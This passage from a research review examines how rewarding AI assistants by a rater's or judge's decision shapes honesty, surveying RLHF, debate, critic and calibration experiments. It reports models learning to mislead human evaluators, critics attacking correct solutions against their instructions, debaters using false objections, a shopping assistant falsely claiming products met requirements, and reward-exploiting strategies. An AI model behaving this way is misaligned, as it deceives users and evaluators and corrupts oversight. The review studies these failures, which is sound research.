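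Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found this effect with real people. Participants answered questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and incomes, then saw advice and could revise their answers. The advice was the average of earlier participants' answers, used as a stand-in for an AI model. Participants changed their answers between 35% and 56% of the time, depending on the task. The researchers used these data to model how people respond to advice, then adjusted the stated confidence to make the final answers as accurate as possible. The adjusted advice overstated its confidence, and people did better with it. The researchers agree that such advice can mislead users, and say their method is unsuitable for practical use.

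Exaggeration that helps one rater can harm another. Someone who believes the false 0.9 would accept a patch with only a 0.7 chance of working. The trainer can limit this by also scoring the assistant's own stated probability. If the two Brier scores count equally, the assistant does best by telling the halfway rater 0.74 instead of 0.9. The rater then ends up at 0.62, so the trainer gives up some of the rater's accuracy for a more honest assistant.

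Raters vary widely in how closely they follow advice. In the question-answering teams studied in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), only 7.7% of final answers differed from both answers that AI systems had suggested. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a judge model that checked the work itself when it had only one side's argument, but often skipped the check when it had opening arguments from both a proposer and a critic. An assistant trained with one kind of rater may therefore learn habits that don't suit another.

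Paying raters to be more careful may not help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. The bonus didn't increase their overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance.

### Wrong labels and imperfect learning

Known answers can be wrong. If a random 10% of the labels are flipped, a claim with a 0.7 chance of being true has a 0.66 chance of being labeled true, so the assistant's expected Brier score is highest when the rater ends up at 0.66. A right-or-wrong reward still favors the same verdict. With the patches' stakes, however, a patch must have a 0.92 chance of being good, rather than 0.83, before the assistant can expect to gain from its acceptance, because the assistant loses 5 whenever the trainer mislabels a good patch that the rater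 accepted.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because the assistant can learn to exploit them. If the trainer's tests miss a certain kind of fault, the assistant gets more reward by helping patches with that fault get accepted. If the person who writes the label has read the assistant's comments, the assistant can influence both the verdict and the label treated as the truth. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that language-model training is robust to erroneous rewards, but doesn't examine which errors cause which results.

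The theory also assumes that the adviser finds and chooses whatever earns the highest reward. Training only reinforces behavior the model produces, and small differences in reward are hard to learn from. In the first example, leaving the rater at 0.7 instead of 0.6 raises the assistant's average Brier score by 0.02. Because individual scores vary widely, estimating the average to within half that difference would take about 1,300 claims. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth.

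The assumption is still more realistic here than for models that only learn to predict past events. Hudson had to alter the training process to give his networks a reason to steer decisions. An assistant rewarded for its rater's verdicts already has that reason, because its reward depends on how its comments influence the rater. The reward can even outweigh the assistant's instructions. In another experiment by Kenton and colleagues, critics received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and those told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway.

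Training on known answers may also fail to prepare an assistant for live decisions. Hudson warns that a model trained only on historical data might behave differently once it detects that it can influence the outcome. An assistant's comments on a new patch may affect how people test, fix and use it, whereas its comments on an old patch can't change whether that patch worked.

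## What have experiments that reward a model by a reader's or judge's decision found?

Few experiments have trained an assistant to help a rater judge another model's work. More often, a model answers a question or solves a problem itself, and its reward depends on how a reader or judge responds. The incentives are similar, because what the model writes influences the decision that determines its reward. In most of these experiments, a second model acts as the reader or judge during training, and people take part only in the final test, if at all.

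### Approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, usually rewards a model for answers that a second model predicts people would approve of. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this also makes the answers more correct. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and its reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

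People had up to three minutes per question or ten minutes per program to judge outputs from before and after training. The outputs from after training were barely more correct, but people approved of them more often.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general model of human preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
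| Stories, model of evaluations for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The evaluators' 58.5% error rate on the story questions is worse than the roughly 50% they would have got by guessing.

Wen and colleagues also found that evaluators became more confident in their mistakes, but the study's payment scheme makes this hard to interpret. Someone who thought a program had a 60% chance of being correct would earn $5.80 on average by claiming to be certain and $3.20 by claiming 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the payment was not a proper scoring rule and warn against treating the stated confidence as a true probability.

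A more serious objection to the story experiments comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who report in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the code cut the stories to less than a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's assessment, more than 85% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that computed the reward was given none of the story, so it could judge only how convincing the argument sounded.

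Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general preference model, gave both models the full story, and switched to a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators often can't check everything.

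Both results fit the theory, since a reward for approval encourages correct answers only if the approver can tell when they are correct. The original experiment shows what can happen when the source of the reward can't check the answer, but it is weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes models misleading.

#### Adding an opponent

A trainer without an answer key can try to keep a judge from approving wrong answers by rewarding a critic for finding mistakes. Kenton and colleagues tested this on a model that solved competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker judge model, which didn't change during training, gave several verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the fraction of verdicts that accepted its solution. In the debate version, a critic wrote an objection before the judge gave its verdicts, and the critic's reward was the fraction that rejected the solution.

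The solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A solver rewarded directly from the answer key reached 77.3%, so adding a critic closed about 45% of the gap between judge-based and answer-key rewards. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had started to fall, and the judge became worse at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. That matters more than the two-point gain, because a trainer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

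In early debate runs without a word limit, the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favored long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. In other early runs, critics that weren't trained alongside the solver gave no improvement.

Hudson's theorem about zero-sum scoring doesn't apply to debate, even though one debater's gain is the other's loss. His advisers are rewarded for being more accurate than each other about an observed outcome, while debaters are rewarded for winning the judge's verdict. A critic in a debate therefore earns nothing by telling the judge that a solution is correct.

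Other research on debate has had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy in 2022 experiments with human debaters and judges. In a 2023 study, debates between skilled people helped, but debates between copies of GPT-4 didn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got positive results when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, while Kenton and colleagues found mixed results without that advantage.

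*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests one reason for the differences. In its tests on code and logic puzzles, debate helped only when the critic recognized correct answers better than the judge did from seeing the answer alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference.

In a further study from 2026, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on easier mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver in that study became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections. Both training experiments used model judges, so neither shows whether the trained critics would help people judge more accurately.

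### Correct verdicts

The critic that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for correct verdicts learned only slowly, even with a fixed solver and a fixed judge. Their other critic, which classified the solutions itself, learned reasonably well, which suggests that the difficulty lay in convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues think the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. This is the closest experiment to the rater assistance described earlier, but they report only a learning curve, not how much the critic improved the judge's accuracy or what the critic learned to write.

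*Critique-RL* (2025) found a different problem when it rewarded a critic based on another model's answers before and after reading the criticism. The other model decided whether to change its answers, and the critic became too conservative, encouraging it to keep the original ones. One possible reason is that the critic can preserve a correct answer without finding anything wrong, whereas correcting a wrong answer requires criticism that is both accurate and persuasive.

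The best evidence involving people comes from the trivia experiment by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues. They generated ten answers to each of 10,000 questions and had a listener model accept or reject each one. They hid the short answer from the listener, so it had to rely mainly on how confident the speaker sounded. They then trained the speaker on about 14,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one whose result they ranked higher.

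To separate the effect of the listener from the effect of the answer key, they also trained a speaker solely to prefer correct answers. With Mistral-7B, the listener gave a higher probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one 54% of the time before training, 58% after training on correctness alone, and 74% after training with the listener. The model trained with the listener also declined to answer about a quarter of the questions, compared with less than 1% before training.

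Human listeners then judged the same model's answers to questions whose answers they didn't already know.

| Listener's decision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 31 | 30 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 32 | 17 |
| Rejected a correct answer | 6 | 7 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 10 | 24 |
| Correct decisions | 41 of 79 (52%) | 54 of 78 (69%) |

The improvement therefore carried over from a model listener to people. But the test had only five participants, and it didn't include the speaker trained on correctness alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement in people's decisions came from training with a listener.

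Listeners may reach more correct verdicts after training and still do worse than if they rejected every answer. With the stakes from the patch example, 1 for accepting a correct answer and −5 for accepting a wrong one, the decisions in the table would be worth −129 before training and −55 after, while rejecting everything would be worth 0.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) found a tradeoff between how accurately a model solved grade-school math problems and how easy its solutions were to judge. It proposed one way to manage this tradeoff, but left to future work how to make solutions easier for people to judge when few or no correct answers are known.

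### The reader's forecast

Band and colleagues tested their logarithmic reward for readers' forecasts on Llama 2 7B, a small language model, which wrote paragraphs related to trivia questions.

Band and colleagues first taught the model to express uncertainty. They had the untrained model write many paragraphs on the same topic, then asked another model to combine them into one. If 90% of the paragraphs gave the same answer, for example, the combined version would express about 90% confidence in it. They trained the model on these examples, then used reinforcement learning, with a third model acting as the reader.

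The probabilities this artificial reader gave to different answers didn't always add up to 1. When they don't, the logarithmic score is no longer proper, because a reader that gives every answer a high probability scores well whichever answer is true. Band and colleagues subtracted a penalty when the total differed from 1, and proved that a large enough penalty makes the score strictly proper again.

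They compared the model trained on forecasts with one rewarded for including the correct answer in its paragraph. Their main measure was calibration error, the average gap between the probability readers stated and how often their forecasts were correct, with forecasts grouped by stated probability. Readers of the model trained on forecasts had much lower calibration error and were at least as accurate. This was true for human and simulated readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions.

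Low calibration error alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A reader who always stated their average accuracy would have no calibration error, but couldn't tell reliable answers from unreliable ones. Band and colleagues checked for this and found that the forecasts covered a wide range of probabilities and were close to the true frequencies across that range. The model also expressed uncertainty sensibly when writing biographies, a task it hadn't been trained on.

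The results therefore matched the theory's prediction, and the improvement carried over to human readers. But the readers were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer, so the experiment can't show how well the method works with raters who have their own evidence and may give the model's statements too much or too little weight.

### The model's own confidence

*Beyond Binary Rewards* asks the model for an answer and a probability q that the answer is correct, with no reader involved. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of q. This is Othman and Sandholm's payment with the model's answer in place of the recommended project, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be correct and stating its true confidence.

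Without the point for correctness, the model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating zero confidence. Under the logarithmic score, this strategy can beat honesty even with that point added. If the best available answer has a 0.6 chance of being correct, a model that gives it and states 0.6 confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence scores 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected score whenever the best answer has less than about a 0.65 chance of being correct.

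The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small language model, on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed at least one necessary paragraph from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The next table compares the results on these questions with averages over six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of questions | Calibration error, same kind of questions | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
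|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correct answers, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Combined reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The combined reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On other datasets, a reward for correct answers left the model worse calibrated than no training did, while the combined reward roughly halved the error. When the model trained on mathematics problems, the combined reward reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10.

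The model rewarded only for correct answers was never trained to state its confidence, so it was easy to beat. The separate confidence model is a fairer comparison. The model trained with the combined reward had lower calibration error than that one too, though only slightly lower on other datasets. These results support using Othman and Sandholm's payment as a training reward when the trainer can check the chosen answer. They don't show whether people understand the stated confidence or act sensibly on it.

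### The result of the decision

The remaining possibility is to reward the model according to how the user's decision turns out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came close to this with a shopping assistant. A simulated customer could buy one of three products or none. The assistant could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. After the conversation, the customer made a choice, and the researchers calculated its utility:

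- 0 for buying nothing;
- −1 for a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement;
- for a suitable product, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

If the cheapest suitable television cost $400 and the customer paid $500 for another suitable one, for example, the utility was 0.8.

Liang and colleagues compared two training signals. In both, a simulated customer said which of two assistants it preferred. The customer gave this opinion immediately after the conversation in one, and after seeing a simulated result of the purchase in the other.

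Training on immediate opinions steadily raised customers' satisfaction, but the utility of their choices fell until it was negative. In one example, none of the products had the screen resolution the customer required, but the assistant claimed that two of them did. Training on later opinions raised both satisfaction and utility, and in the same example the assistant said that no product was suitable. Liang and colleagues found similar results for restaurant recommendations and advice about courses, and the assistant trained on later opinions also did better in a study with human participants.

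The method works because the model that simulates the result isn't given the conversation. The assistant can influence what the customer buys, but it can't make a bad product look good in the simulation. Even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, the assistant gains nothing by encouraging false hopes about the result.

This supports the idea of judging advice after the outcome, but it doesn't test giving the assistant a share. The researchers measured the results by utility but trained the assistant only on which of two assistants the customer preferred. A single comparison doesn't show how strong the preference was, so it can't distinguish a slightly overpriced television from one that doesn't meet the customer's needs at all.

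None of these experiments rewards an assistant with a share in the value of its rater's verdict. None trains a critic on a proper score of a judge's probability that another model's work is correct, and none compares all four kinds of reward on the same task. In the experiments that reward correct verdicts, the judge or listener is always a model during training. Both those experiments and the ones on readers' forecasts use questions with known answers, so they can't show what happens when the trainer sees results only for work that the rater accepts.
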